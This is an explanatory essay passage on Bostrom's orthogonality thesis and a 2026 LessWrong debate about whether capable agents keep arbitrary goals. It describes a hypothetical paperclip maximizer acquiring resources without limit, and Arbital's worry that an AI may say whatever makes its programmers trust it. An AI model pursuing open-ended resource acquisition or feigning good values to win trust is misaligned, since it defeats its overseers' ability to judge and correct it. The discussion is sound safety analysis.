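*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives an example with an even smaller goal, making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, a machine that maximizes expected utility could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less than the last, but if the machine has nothing better to do and testing has no drawbacks, it could go on acquiring resources and testing indefinitely.

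The general principle is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He means that nearly all such combinations are logically possible. He adds in a note that giving a superintelligent machine a goal that respects human beings may not be easy in practice, even for someone who knows how to build the machine. The thesis is separate from the complexity of value. Arbital explains that orthogonality means a capable AI won't automatically do the right thing, while complexity of value means the right thing takes a lot of work to specify. Orthogonality could still be true if human values were very simple, but building a good AI might then not be especially hard.

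Orthogonality also means that fluent moral conversation is weak evidence about an AI's ultimate goals. Arbital warns that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. That suspicion made more sense for a machine that had seen few moral examples than for language models, which clearly can draw their answers from the enormous amount of human moral argument in their training data. But knowing the source of a model's answers doesn't establish its ultimate goals.

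In 2026 a writer on LessWrong challenged the stronger forms of the orthogonality thesis. He accepted that very strange minds are possible, but denied that a mind able to reflect on itself and improve itself would keep a crude goal it had picked up in training. To do so, he argued, it would have to be perceptive enough to outwit everyone else yet never notice that its goal was an accident. He also argued that competition favors agents whose goals lead them to increase their intelligence and keep their options open, and that over time they would displace agents whose goal is to make paperclips.

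Critics replied that the thesis is about which goals someone could design, not which goals are likely to arise through competition. Its strong form adds only that pursuing a goal needn't be any harder for an intelligent agent than the goal itself makes it. One critic wasn't sure that this holds for every goal, and wondered whether a mind could fill the universe with paperclips while sincerely believing that 4 is prime. An agent that notices its goal is an accident also has no reason to drop it unless it already cares where its goals come from. Most people, for example, still like sugar even though they know that evolution gave them the taste for it.

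Another reader suggested that one agent might simply win and face no more competition. The writer answered that even a single ruling power has to deal with errors, new circumstances and conflict among its own parts. He cited the British Empire, which was highly inventive at its height and later broke up. This makes it reasonable to doubt that any agent could keep one goal forever, but it does not show that successful agents would have rich goals. The writer himself expected the end point, if there is one, to be the pursuit of more intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips. An agent with that single ultimate goal would still behave in very complicated ways.
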